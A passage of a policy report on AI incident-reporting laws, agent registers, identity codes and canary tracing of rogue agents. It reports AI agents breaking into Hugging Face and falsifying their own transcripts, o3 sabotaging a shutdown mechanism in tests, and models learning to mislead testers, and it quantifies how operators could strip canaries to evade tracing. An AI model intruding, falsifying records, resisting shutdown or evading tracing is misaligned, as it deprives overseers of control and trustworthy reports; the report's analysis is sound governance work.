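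The public will learn even less, because all three states exempt developers' incident reports from public records laws. California's legislature sensibly argued that releasing the details could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. California also lets developers and members of the public file reports confidentially, through a portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Lawmakers and the governor may see the reports, although the state may first redact what companies call trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025).

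Each state must also publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The summaries must be anonymous and combine information from several reports. Few companies are large enough to fall under these laws, so any detailed description of an incident would probably identify the company. The summaries may therefore have to leave out what other developers most need to know.

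Reports may also reach prosecutors. Illinois developers must send theirs to the attorney general as well as the emergency management agency, and New York's office must consider passing reports on. Since the attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework, an honest report could be used as evidence against the company that filed it.

Suppose a large developer in New York ignores its own framework and a reportable incident follows. If it reports the incident and the attorney general wins the highest penalty for a first violation, it pays $1 million. If it doesn't report and the state finds out, it could pay that plus $3 million for failing to report. The expected penalty is therefore lower for staying silent than for reporting whenever the chance of discovery is below 25%. In California, where every violation has the same $1 million cap, the threshold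 is 50%. Prosecutors may show leniency to a company that comes forward, but none of the three laws guarantees it the protection that pilots get.

Employees could raise the chance that violations are discovered. California and Illinois forbid developers to punish staff who work on these risks for telling the authorities about a violation or a serious danger to the public. New York's rewritten RAISE Act has no such section. No state offers a reward like the $1 million that went to the engineer who exposed the *Caribbean Princess*.

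Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones face penalties for failing to do so. A start-up with a very capable model and $100 million in revenue would have to report an incident but would face no fine under these laws if it didn't.

### Outside auditors in Illinois

From 2028, each large developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists this requirement among the main differences from the other two states' laws. The auditor must have access to experts in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

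The developer must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read this material on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The state also gets a redacted copy.

This arrangement is more regular than METR's voluntary inquiry at OpenAI. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, much as a shipowner chooses a classification society. When one society withdrew its approval of the *San Marco*, another was willing to certify it. An auditor that hopes to keep a client has some reason to be lenient, even without any other financial tie.

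The audit also checks only whether the developer followed its own framework and the law's rules on publication, so a company with weak standards can pass by meeting them. It does not cover the separate part of the law that requires developers to report incidents. The framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to critical incidents, so an auditor has a reason to look at them, but the law does not clearly require the auditor to check that the company reported every reportable incident to the state.

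### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The state had already said that OpenAI did not have to report the attack. These positions are consistent because SB 53 adds to a developer's duties under other laws rather than replacing them.

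A lawsuit could cover questions that METR's inquiry left out, such as why OpenAI let testing continue after the June alert. A court can order a company to hand over documents and make its staff testify, which no official can do under SB 53. But California did not sue until four months after the attack, and its claims are still unproven.

The case also depended on OpenAI's disclosure of the attack, since California might not otherwise have known whom to sue. Other developers will notice that OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily and is now in court. That is not a good reason to drop a sound case, but it makes voluntary disclosure a weaker substitute for a legal duty to disclose.

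### Proposals in Congress

No federal law fills the gap. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it. Federal securities rules require public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident only if they decide that it matters to investors, and then within four business days. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents how safe its systems are, but only if somebody discovers the misrepresentation.

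Several proposals in Congress would go further, and they would fill different gaps in the state laws. H.R. 9477, a House bill, combines mandatory incident reports with subpoenas and protection for those who report. Subpoenas would help an authority prove a breach, and protection would make it less risky to admit one. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow orders to shut systems down, the closest equivalent to detaining a ship. A draft called the Great American AI Act would introduce licensed auditors. If the licensing body could withdraw a licence, auditors would have a reason to be strict that they lack under Illinois's rules.

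Two other bills focus more on learning from failures. Senator Mark Warner's bill would track AI incidents, and one from November 2026 would create a board to review them. In September, the Senate was also considering a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary seek evidence that companies were taking precautions against harm.

The FRONTIER Act would override state laws, and the effect would depend on the federal rules that replaced them. Losing New York's register would matter little if Congress required independent investigations and gave someone the power to carry them out. But if Congress did little more than override the state laws, the country would have even less information about incidents than it does now.

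The states have already planned for a federal reporting law. California and New York may let developers follow it instead of the state's own reporting rules if it is at least as strict, though developers would still have to send New York copies of their reports. Illinois would also require the federal law to include comparable outside audits. Without them, it could not replace Illinois's reporting rules unless Congress overrode the state's law.

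### GovAI's recommendations and the case for narrow rules

The research organisation GovAI used the break-in to argue for broader reporting rules in both the states and the EU. Its brief of September 2026 recommends that lawmakers:

- include near misses in compulsory reporting
- cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
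- require more reliable ways to attribute actions to agents
- specify which data frontier developers must preserve
- test "safe harbour" arrangements that encourage early and candid reports
- make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry

The first of these would probably make the most difference. The state laws already cover internal use to some extent, and adding evaluations alone would not have caught the break-in, because nobody was hurt. Wei and Heim also count near misses as incidents, and point out that incident data can help insurers estimate risks and developers prevent a repeat.

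OpenAI erased its agents' earlier messages when it rebuilt its software store, which strongly supports the recommendation on data. None of the three state laws requires a developer to keep logs of what its agents do. They mostly require it to keep unredacted versions of documents it has published.

Safe harbours are harder to judge, because the protection Denmark gave its air traffic controllers suits honest mistakes better than a company's decision to save money on safeguards. A reasonable compromise would protect a company from penalties based on its own prompt report, but leave it liable for deliberate violations and for anything it concealed.

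There is also a serious case for keeping the rules narrow. Reports take time to write and read, and many trivial ones could hide an important one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, emphasises getting "actionable information to the right sets of actors". Detailed reports of near misses could also describe weaknesses that nobody has fixed, and a state office that collected them would be an attractive target for hackers.

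The burden of filing is probably the weakest of these objections. NHTSA's forecasts for car crashes work out to roughly two hours of paperwork per crash. Investigating an incident properly takes far more work, but a careful developer should be doing that anyway. Secrecy is a better reason to delay publication and remove details than to avoid telling the state.

The risk of over-reporting depends on how the law is worded. A state could add a fifth kind of event to its definition, in which a frontier model gains unauthorised access to somebody else's computer system, whether or not anyone is hurt. That would have covered the break-in and produced a manageable number of reports. Anthropic, for example, found only four incidents of unauthorised access to real systems in its cybersecurity tests. The wording is also specific enough to address much of Hochul's complaint. It would still not have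 covered the warnings in May and June, when, as far as anyone knows, the agents had not yet broken into another company.

### Agents and models below the threshold

Matias and Zhang (2026) wrote *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo on New York's law, for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University. They make the more basic objection that a threshold based on computing power cannot account for agents. An agent's danger depends on how independently it works, where people use it and what tools it has. A modest model with access to a company's payments could do more damage than a very large one that only answers questions.

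Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. If someone released such a worm using a model below the threshold, New York would get no report from the model's developer. Even a developer above the threshold might not know about the attack if its model was open-weight. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including companies that host or deploy models.

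The memo raises two further problems that a lower threshold would not solve. There are no agreed standards for reporting or analysing AI incidents, so reports from different companies may be impossible to compare. Training by trial and error can also reward a model for misleading the people who test or investigate it, and researchers have no reliable way to prevent that. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own transcripts, which is some evidence for this concern.

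Matias and Zhang are right about what the threshold misses, but it has advantages over their alternative. Before training begins, a developer can estimate how much computing power it will use and know whether the law will apply. "Autonomy" and "deployment context" are much harder to measure, and they can change whenever an operator connects a new tool. A law built on them could cover thousands of small businesses and hobbyists without their knowing it. California at least requires its technology department to review the definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

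It may be better to keep the threshold for duties that only a developer can carry out, such as publishing a framework, and to require incident reports based on what happened. Data breach laws already work this way. All 50 states require companies to notify people when certain personal information is exposed, whatever software caused the breach. A similar rule for agents could require a hosting company or a business that deploys an agent to report a serious intrusion, even if a small open-weight model caused it.

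That would bring in reports from people who can see the damage, but they would often not know whose agent had caused it, as was the case for Hugging Face in July.

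## Identity codes and registers for AI agents

Governments and researchers have proposed identity codes, registers and tracing methods that could show whose agent caused an incident. Anyone who wants to register agents must first decide what counts as an agent.

### What counts as one agent

Suppose a company sells an agent that books hotel rooms. It runs on two models from other developers, a large one that plans the trip and a cheap one that compares prices. On one day 10,000 customers use it. For each customer the software starts one copy of the large model and five of the cheap one. One copy gets stuck and sends the same hotel 4,000 booking requests in an hour.

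| What the register lists | Number of entries | What the hotel could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 2 | Who trained the models |
| Products | 1 | Which company sells the agent |
| People the agent acts for | 10,000 | Which customer's agent it was |
| Running copies | 60,000 a day | Which copy sent the requests |

The hotel learns any of this only if the requests carry the matching identifier. Even then, which entry is useful depends on the purpose. A regulator that found a fault in the cheap model would want the list of models, while a hotel seeking compensation would want the customer or the seller. Only a list of running copies would let someone stop the faulty copy and keep the other 59,999 running. But that list would grow by almost 22 million entries a year, nearly all for copies that no longer exist. New York's register lists only large frontier developers, so it might not include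 the seller.

Agents also change while they run. Arbel and colleagues compare them to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced every plank. An agent's owner can replace its model, instructions and memory in the same way. A real ship's IMO number stays with its hull, but an agent has no equivalent permanent part, and nobody has settled when it becomes a different agent.

Much current thinking goes back to *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), in which Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. The identifier would link to information about that instance and others of its kind, so that someone could check a safety certificate or find out whom to contact.

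### China's filings and its plans for agents

China already registers some algorithms and AI services. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion or mobilise people have had to file them with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. The filing names the provider, describes the algorithm and includes a self-assessment. Rules from August 2023 extended the duty to generative AI services with similar influence, which also need a security assessment. Products that only call a model someone else has filed go through a simpler local registration. Bird & Bird's *China TMT Bi-monthly Update* (2025) counted 93 newly filed and 74 registered generative AI services in the CAC's announcements that summer.

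These filings cover models and products. They would help a Chinese hotel find the booking company, but they don't list customers or running copies.

In May 2026 the CAC and two other government bodies issued "implementation opinions" on agents, and accounts differ on how much they require. In a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that the Chinese document "calls for" a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, capabilities and certificates. In its commentary, Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) tells companies that agents in sensitive sectors "will face" filing, testing and recalls.

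The official text, which Geopolitechs also translates, is more tentative about the register. It says to "explore the creation of agent registration platforms", but doesn't set a deadline, name anyone to run them or require any company to sign up. The passage on sensitive sectors is firmer, but it is addressed to the CAC and the relevant regulators, who are told to decide where companies may use agents and to apply filing, testing and recalls in line with existing laws and standards. For entertainment and office work, the text relies mostly on self-assessment, reporting and rules set by platforms.

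The opinions announce plans and give regulators instructions, but a company would have to register its agents only once a regulator turned the plan into a rule. Chinese companies may well prepare before then, since the regulators who would write the rules have said what they want.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) presents the Opinions as a way to carry out a national policy that aims for more than 70% adoption of agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027. Officials who have to meet that target have a reason to keep registration requirements light.

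Technical standards may arrive sooner than legal duties. A Chinese standard for connecting agents, from June 2026, provides for digital identities. Bengio and colleagues describe two related national projects, *Agent Identity Code* and *Agent Identity Management*, which would set common rules for registering agents and issuing their credentials. Under these rules, both the software package and each running instance would have an identity. This is a sensible answer to the counting problem, and aviation authorities do much the same when they approve a design and then register each aircraft. The booking agent would have one code for the product and tens of thousands of short-lived codes for its copies, which software could issue automatically.

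### Estonia's code for a personal agent

An Estonian proposal would give an AI agent its own identification code, linked to a person. Estonia's residents already have personal codes, which they use with a digital identity to sign documents and deal with public services. The plan has since narrowed to one agent per individual.

That limit makes the codes easy to count. If all the booking company's customers were Estonian, they would need at most 10,000 codes, and a hotel that received one would know that the request could be traced to an identifiable person. The code would not show which of the customer's six running copies had gone wrong. The limit could also be awkward for someone who uses one agent for travel and another for taxes.

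Security experts warned against the scheme in October 2026. Its defenders replied that it extends an existing system that lets people authorise others to act for them.

This addresses worries about legal responsibility well, because the law has long experience with representatives. It is less convincing on security. A human representative would ignore a web page that told her to empty her client's bank account, but an agent may obey instructions hidden in a page, an attack known as prompt injection. Its identity code would still be valid during the attack.

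### Proving identity at the door

Bengio and colleagues include "traceable identity" among ten principles for managing agents. They want each agent to have a unique, verifiable identifier and non-transferable credentials that are limited in scope and time. Other parties could then check whom they are dealing with, and investigators could attribute an action afterwards. The identifier would also help someone intervene when an agent malfunctions.

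Some identity codes for AI agents already exist. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent adds a cryptographic signature to each web request it sends. Only OpenAI has the private key that makes the signature, but any website can check it with a published key. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, verifies signed agents in a similar way. Google Cloud ties an agent's credentials to the computing environment where it runs, so stolen credentials don't work elsewhere.

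A signature that identifies an agent as ChatGPT doesn't identify who sent it. The OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, therefore argues that agents should stop posing as their users and instead prove both their own identity and their permission to act for a particular person. The hotel might then see that a request came from the booking company's agent, acting for one customer, with permission to book one room for up to $300. It could accept the first request and automatically reject the other 3,999.

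These protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that they cannot show whether anyone validly granted it that authority. For example, a stolen password also gives technical permission.

The larger difficulty is that an agent can leave its signature off. If the hotel refused every unsigned request, it would turn away most of its guests, because people using ordinary browsers don't sign their requests either. An agent can therefore avoid identification by posing as a human guest.

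### A company form for agents

Arbel and colleagues would make identification compulsory for both sides of a transaction. They propose a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name.

A public registry would record each A-corp's owner, identification number and public key. The matching private key would go to a managing agent, which could issue limited tokens to other agents. One token might let an agent spend up to $100, while another might let it read settings but not change them. A seller would check the token against the registry in a fraction of a second before accepting an order. A forged certificate, like those fraudsters sell to falsely flagged ships, would fail this check because the forger would not have the private key.

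The seller would not normally see the owner's name. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a card payment, in which the shop knows that the card is valid and the bank knows whose it is. The owner would have little privacy if anyone could look up the name in the registry, and elsewhere they say that changes of ownership should be public.

The A-corp removes the need to count agents. It can cover one running copy or thousands, and the law would treat anything a copy did with the A-corp's credentials as the A-corp's own act. The booking company could form a single A-corp for all its customers, or each customer could own one. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding an A-corp to discourage people from creating one for every copy.

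### Punishing the agent itself

Arbel and colleagues want the law to link each agent to a human and also to identify the agent itself. They argue that a careful owner often cannot predict or prevent what an agent does, and that fining the owner in those cases deters nothing. They say the law should then be able to make the agent itself worse off. This requires what they call "thick" identification, the ability to tell apart agents with separate, stable goals.

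Identical twins, Anna and Betty, illustrate the problem. If Anna always takes the blame for Betty's offences and Betty doesn't care about Anna, Betty has no reason to stop. If each twin is happy as long as either gets her way, Anna will gladly confess to everything while Betty carries on. A court has to know how the twins' goals are related to choose a punishment that works, and it usually can't know this about a crowd of AI copies from several developers.

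An A-corp is supposed to make this unnecessary. Any agent needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, and it would hold these through the A-corp, so a fine would leave it with less of both. The managing agent would therefore give broad permissions only to agents it trusted to share its goals, and narrow ones to the rest. If it trusted the wrong agents, they would spend the A-corp's money on their own projects, and the A-corp would eventually go broke. Over time, the surviving A-corps should each behave like a single agent that responds to fines.

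This ingenious argument is mostly a prediction. It assumes that agents will protect a budget over months or years because they may need it later. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when its instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". That suggests a model can treat a threat to itself differently from a threat to its computer, but the tests are weak evidence that a group of agents would run a law-abiding company. Selection is also slow, and a failing A-corp can hurt people before it goes bankrupt.

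The case for linking agents to owners doesn't depend on any of this. A legislature could adopt the registry for that purpose and leave the punishment of agents for later.

### What compulsory checks would cost

Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary registration would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle has no chance to check its credentials beforehand. A money launderer prefers not to know who is paying, and an honest shop may decide that checking is too much trouble. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require agents that take economically significant actions to register, and require businesses and platforms to verify them, much as banks must verify their customers. A business that failed to check could share liability for any harm the agent caused, and unregistered agents would lose access to the financial system.

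Businesses would have to install the checks, wait for them to run and turn away some customers. This would add little to what a bank already does, but it could be a nuisance for a family-run hotel. Arbel and colleagues propose a lighter version that would cover only high-risk areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure, which seems a better place to start.

Agents that pose as people are a harder problem for the proposal. Humans would face no new checks, so the hotel can carry out its duty to verify an agent only if it already knows it is dealing with one. Payment companies and sellers of computing power would probably make better checkpoints than ordinary shops, because they already need to know who their customers are.

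Limited liability is another drawback. If an owner puts $10,000 into an A-corp and its agent does $250,000 of damage, the victim can recover at most $10,000 from the A-corp. Courts could still hold the owner liable for giving harmful instructions, being negligent or leaving the A-corp badly underfunded. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability at first, partly because it would encourage people to register, but they would consider unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it. Compulsory insurance might protect victims without removing the incentive to register.

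If the law treats everything done with an A-corp's credentials as the A-corp's own act, a thief who steals them can make an innocent owner's A-corp liable. That rule would encourage owners to protect their credentials. But OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face with exposed credentials, and some owners in any large registry would carelessly expose theirs too.

Arbel and colleagues also address the objection that A-corps would make AI agents rich. A hostile agent could behave well for years while it built up resources, and humans could gradually lose control of the economy. They reply that wealth held in a registered company is easier to tax or confiscate than wealth an agent has hidden, and that agents with a lawful way to pursue their goals have less reason to rebel. The first point is persuasive for assets a court can reach. The second depends on the agents' goals, which nobody can reliably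 determine.

### Tracing an agent after it does harm

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) starts with an agent that shows no identification. Most capable agents use a model rented from the vendor that hosts it, so whatever the agent passes to the model goes through the vendor's servers under a customer's account. The vendor can see that account but doesn't know what happened to the victim, who sees only what the agent does.

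Their protocol connects the two with a "canary", a distinctive signal that someone plants where the agent will read it. For the hotel, it would work like this:

1. The hotel reports the flood of requests to an authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. The authority has the hotel answer one request with an unusual reference code.
2. The authority notes when the agent read the answer. It sends the code and a narrow time window to each participating vendor.
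3. Each vendor searches its logs for that window, looking for sessions in which the code reached the model.
4. The vendor that finds a match identifies the account. It can warn the customer or suspend the account, or give the details to the authority for an investigation.

Nobody has to register in advance, and the agent's owner doesn't have to cooperate. If the agent doesn't accept messages, the authority can plant the code on a page or server that it expects the agent to visit next. If the authority guesses wrong, it gets no evidence, but it doesn't implicate anybody else.

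Reference codes work very well when nobody is trying to hide. In the tests, the search found every code that reached the model, but some never reached it because agents often strip or summarise web pages before passing them on. When a filter removed tracking data, 90% of codes placed in filenames still got through, compared with 24% of those in a page's hidden metadata.

### When the owner tries to hide

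An owner who knows about the protocol can have software rewrite everything before it reaches the model, which destroys an exact code. For this case, Chocron and colleagues use properties of the content, such as a caller's mood or a page's layout. A single property is weak evidence, since many callers are angry, for example. The authority therefore secretly picks a combination of properties, and the vendor looks for sessions that contain enough of them.

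In the conversation tests there were *n* = 30 possible properties. If the authority plants *k* = 5 of them, there are 142,506 possible combinations. The vendor might count a session as a match if it finds at least *m* = 3. To escape, the owner must remove at least *k* − *m* + 1 of the planted properties, here three, without knowing which they are. If the owner removes *s* properties from everything the agent reads, the chance of escape is

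P(escape) = Σ C(*s*, *i*) · C(*n* − *s*, *k* − *i*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and the sum runs from *i* = *k* − *m* + 1 to the smaller of *k* and *s*. Removing 15 of the 30 properties gives an even chance of escape, and removing 20 gives about 81%. To be certain, the owner must remove 28. These figures assume that the removal works perfectly and that the vendor detects everything left.

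Removing that much should also damage information that the agent needs. The tests measured how often the vendor recognised marked sessions with five planted properties:

| Setting | No evasion | General rewording | Removal of known properties | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

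Rewording alone did little to prevent recognition. An owner who knew the full list of properties was much better at avoiding recognition in conversations, which are short and give each property few places to appear. Planting more properties makes recognition harder to avoid. In a separate test with nine properties, removal cut recognition only from 100% to 84.7%. Removal also stripped out 28% of names and similar details and 27% of numbers, which would seriously handicap an agent trying to run a scam. In the hacking exercises with six planted properties, removal lowered the agent's success rate from 39% to 17%.

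An owner could instead abandon any session that looked as if it might contain a canary. Under one strict setting, this also meant dropping 84% of ordinary conversations, which is more than most scammers could tolerate.

### False matches and other limits

The last column of the table is the most worrying. Suppose a vendor handles 100,000 conversations during the time window, and one of them belongs to the agent. At a false match rate of 1.5%, the search would also return about 1,500 unrelated conversations. A stricter setting, which planted nine properties and required at least six to match, reduced the rate to 0.2%. The search would still return about 200 unrelated conversations, and it would miss the right one 21% of the time.

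An investigator could reasonably start with a list of 200, but suspending every account on it would be reckless. The authority could repeat the test with a new set of properties and keep only the sessions that matched both times. If the errors were independent, fewer than one innocent conversation would remain on average. The errors probably aren't fully independent, because some people's conversations naturally contain many of the properties.

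The tests also have weaknesses. The conversations were synthetic, and the estimate of false matches was based on only 150 unmarked hacking sessions. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to recognise.

Even a correct match identifies only an account. The customer may have opened it with false details, or a thief may be using it. The search also works only if the vendor kept the model's inputs and is willing to answer. Owners who fear being traced could move to a vendor that refuses to answer.

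The protocol could be abused too. A government could plant a distinctive phrase in a leaked document to find out which journalist had asked an AI model about it. Chocron and colleagues would limit requests to authorised bodies, keep records of them and have the vendor review each match before acting. Those safeguards would be only about as trustworthy as the body that authorises the requests.

Tracing might have helped Hugging Face in July 2026. Any text an agent has read can serve as a canary if it is long and unusual enough, so a canary need not be planted in advance. Hugging Face could have asked vendors to search for the contents of a private file that the intruding agents had opened. OpenAI would have had to search the records of its own tests as well as its customers' accounts, because most of the agents ran on an unreleased model. It might then have identified the agents several days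 sooner.

Malicious operators also use hosted models. Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on roughly thirty targets, and one person who combined Claude Code with an OpenAI model to break into several Mexican government bodies. Neither would have presented honest credentials. Tracing can work on agents like these, while an identity check can at most deny them access.

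But if the agent's owner runs an open-weight model on a private machine, no vendor has a log to search. A website that required credentials could still turn the agent away, but the site's operator would learn only that the agent had none, much as police learn little from a drone that isn't broadcasting Remote ID.

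## Which tools carry over to AI agents and which do not

A website can refuse an agent that shows no credentials, but the agent can then try another site. Port officials rarely have that problem, because a ship they detain stays in port. Whether registers, records and inspection work on AI agents depends largely on how many of a port's advantages the authorities can reproduce.

### Six conditions

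| Condition | Ships | Aircraft | Driverless cars | Trading algorithms | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thing that can be counted | Yes, by hull | Yes, by aircraft and by design | Yes, by vehicle | Yes, by codes the firm assigns | Products and accounts, but hardly running copies |
| A gatekeeper it must pass | Ports, though some ships avoid strict ones | Airports and national airspace | The permit office | Brokers and exchanges | Only if it needs a hosted model, a rented server or a payment |
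| Records it cannot alter | No, but false entries may clash with the ship's tanks | Mostly, though new audio replaces old | Mostly, but the company holds them | Yes, at the exchange | Only if somebody else keeps them out of its reach |
| An inspection that shows normal behaviour | Largely | Largely, though certification missed the 737 MAX's flaw | Partly | Partly | Uncertain |
| A stop order that works | In port, but rarely at sea | Yes, for a whole design | Yes, within one state | Yes, but completed trades stand | On a hosted service, but not for downloaded copies |
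| States that accept one another's checks | Yes, with port inspection as a backup | Yes | California's permit covers only California | Within the EU | Hardly any |

None of the four older sectors meets every condition, but each has found ways to compensate. For instance, a broker can refuse a trading algorithm's orders even though nobody can impound the algorithm.

Rules are harder to enforce on AI agents because most of the answers in the last column depend on where the agent runs, which the operator chooses. Unlike an airline, which has to use airports, the operator can move the agent to another computer.

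### One fraud in three settings

Suppose a fraudster sells cheap road haulage, charging customers $2,000 a load. His AI agent then books a trucking company in the name of a real furniture maker, which has good credit and knows nothing about the booking. The trucking company delivers the load and bills the furniture maker $2,500, due in 30 days. The agent makes 40 bookings a day. If nobody questions a bill until the first one falls due, it will have made 1,200 bookings worth $3 million.

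**On the developer's own service,** nearly every tool works. The developer has the customer's account and payment details and a log of each booking. It might not spot the fraud by itself, since honest freight agents also book lorries for other companies. But once the furniture maker complains, the police can ask the developer to search its logs for the trucking company's booking references. The developer can suspend the account, which stops every copy of the agent running under it. If the model impersonates companies too readily, the developer can correct that for all its customers at once.

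The fraudster may have opened the account under a false name, and he can try to open another. There is also little time to investigate. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for its Fable 5 model, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). If a developer deleted its logs after 30 days, the record of the first booking would disappear at about the time the bill came due.

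If the fraudster runs an open-weight model on a rented cloud server, the model's developer has no account to suspend and no log to search, but the cloud host can still switch off the server. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* notes that a host can restrict or end access to rented computing power at any stage, and that its billing records show how much each customer uses. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, hosts can also tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, mostly from non-confidential information they already have.

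None of that would reveal the fraud, because 40 bookings a day look like the work of any small business. The host needs a complaint that can be traced to its server. The trucking company may have recorded the internet address the bookings came from, and the host can match the address and time to a customer. The match fails if the agent sent its traffic through other companies' services, as OpenAI's agents did with some of their traffic. If the match succeeds, the host can copy the server's disk before switching it off, but the fraudster may have altered or deleted any logs on it.

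Inspection is easier here in one way, because an investigator can download the same model and test it without anyone's permission. But the test would not include the fraudster's instructions or any changes he made to the model.

**An agent on the fraudster's own computer** has no host either. Some capable models run on ordinary hardware. In November, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote about running Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, on his laptop. No company can suspend the fraudster's agent, and police would have to find the computer to seize it.

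A website may also be unable to tell an agent from its owner. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for businesses and public services, warns that an agent working in its owner's browser can send a website the same cookies and device signals as the owner. He recommends checking the agent and also putting safeguards on the action, such as a spending cap, a fresh request for confirmation, a receipt and a way to undo it.

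For the trucking company, that could mean phoning the furniture maker before giving it credit and capping new customers' credit at $5,000, or two bookings. The fraudster would then need to defraud 600 trucking companies to reach $3 million. These precautions work equally well against human fraudsters and don't require anyone to know that an agent is involved.

The money also leaves a trail in all three settings. The fraudster's customers paid $2.4 million into a bank account, and the bank should have checked who opened it. But an agent that spreads a computer worm may never use a bank account, so investigators would have much less to follow.

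### Who could play the part of a port

A good gatekeeper sees enough to recognise a problem, can refuse service, and is hard to avoid. Model providers do well on the first two because they hold the agent's inputs and can cut it off within minutes. But an operator who accepts a somewhat weaker model can avoid them by using an open-weight model.

Cloud hosts see less, but they also cover open-weight models run on rented machines. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require cloud providers to verify their customers, as banks do. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a similar rule that would have required cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report certain transactions that could result in the training of large AI models (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024). AGORA's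 *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

That rule would have done little about the freight fraud. The fraudster was running a model, not training one, and if he was American, the host would not have had to check his identity. *Beyond Training* (2026) considers extending customer checks to those who run models and finds this harder than checking those who train them. Companies that train large models are few and rent computers for long periods, whereas requests to run a model are small, numerous and often automated. But a host can verify a customer once, when the account opens, so the volume of requests hinders monitoring more than identification.

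*Beyond Training* also cites an argument that capable open-weight models have made the cloud partly obsolete as a control point. This is true of one agent on a laptop, but running thousands of copies of a very large model still requires a data centre. Customer checks would therefore probably be most useful against big operations. Lawfare noted that the American proposal for such checks could cause concern abroad about privacy, dependence on American technology firms and the reach of US law.

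App stores control which apps people can download to their phones. They can't stop anyone from using the same service through a website, and an agent on a server doesn't need an app.

Payment networks are more promising. *Beyond the Sum* (2025) says they already require official identification and a physical address from account holders. Processors such as Stripe also analyse browsers and behaviour to check that a human is paying. The paper treats these checks as barriers to useful agents, but they also do some of what port inspections do for ships.

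The barriers may be coming down. Loosemore reports that payment networks are investing heavily in purchases by agents, and that early schemes combine a signed instruction, a tightly restricted means of payment and a proper record. This approach is probably better than keeping agents out, because the network can refuse one suspicious payment and still allow the agent's legitimate purchases. It doesn't help with agents that make no payments. The freight agent booked on credit, so a payment network would have had a record only of the money coming in to its owner.

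Private gatekeepers also have their own interests. *Delegation Rights* (2026) warns that a platform that bans all agents, even ones its users have authorised, may be protecting itself from a new intermediary. An online shop could say it was blocking agents for security when it mainly wanted to stop them from comparing prices. Port officials don't have this conflict of interest because they don't compete with the ships. If the law relies on companies to turn agents away, it should probably limit the grounds for refusal and let operators appeal.

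### What national blocks have achieved

Governments have sometimes tried to block an AI service within their countries. In spring 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT, and the company made the service unavailable there for about four weeks. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make users appear to be in another country, rose sharply within days. Use of Tor, a network that hides where its users are, also rose. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that individual productivity recovered fairly quickly after the block. The block may have been more effective in offices because, as *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) points out, many organisations forbid such tools on their devices.

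OpenAI wanted to return to Italy, but DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, told the Garante when questioned in January 2025 that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to. It had removed its app from Italian app stores, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025). The Garante ordered a block anyway, but people who had already installed the app could still use it and the website still worked, as Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*. DeepSeek had also published the parameters of its R1 model, which no order to the company could recall.

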